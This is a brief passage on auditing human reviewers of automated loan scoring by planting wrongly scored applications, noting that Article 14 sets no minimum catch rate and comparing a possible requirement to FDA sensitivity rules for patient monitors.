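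A bank could also test its reviewers by planting wrongly scored loan applications, though the result would cover only the kinds of error it planted. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate for human reviewers, but a regulator could then require one, as the FDA requires a minimum sensitivity from the patient monitor.
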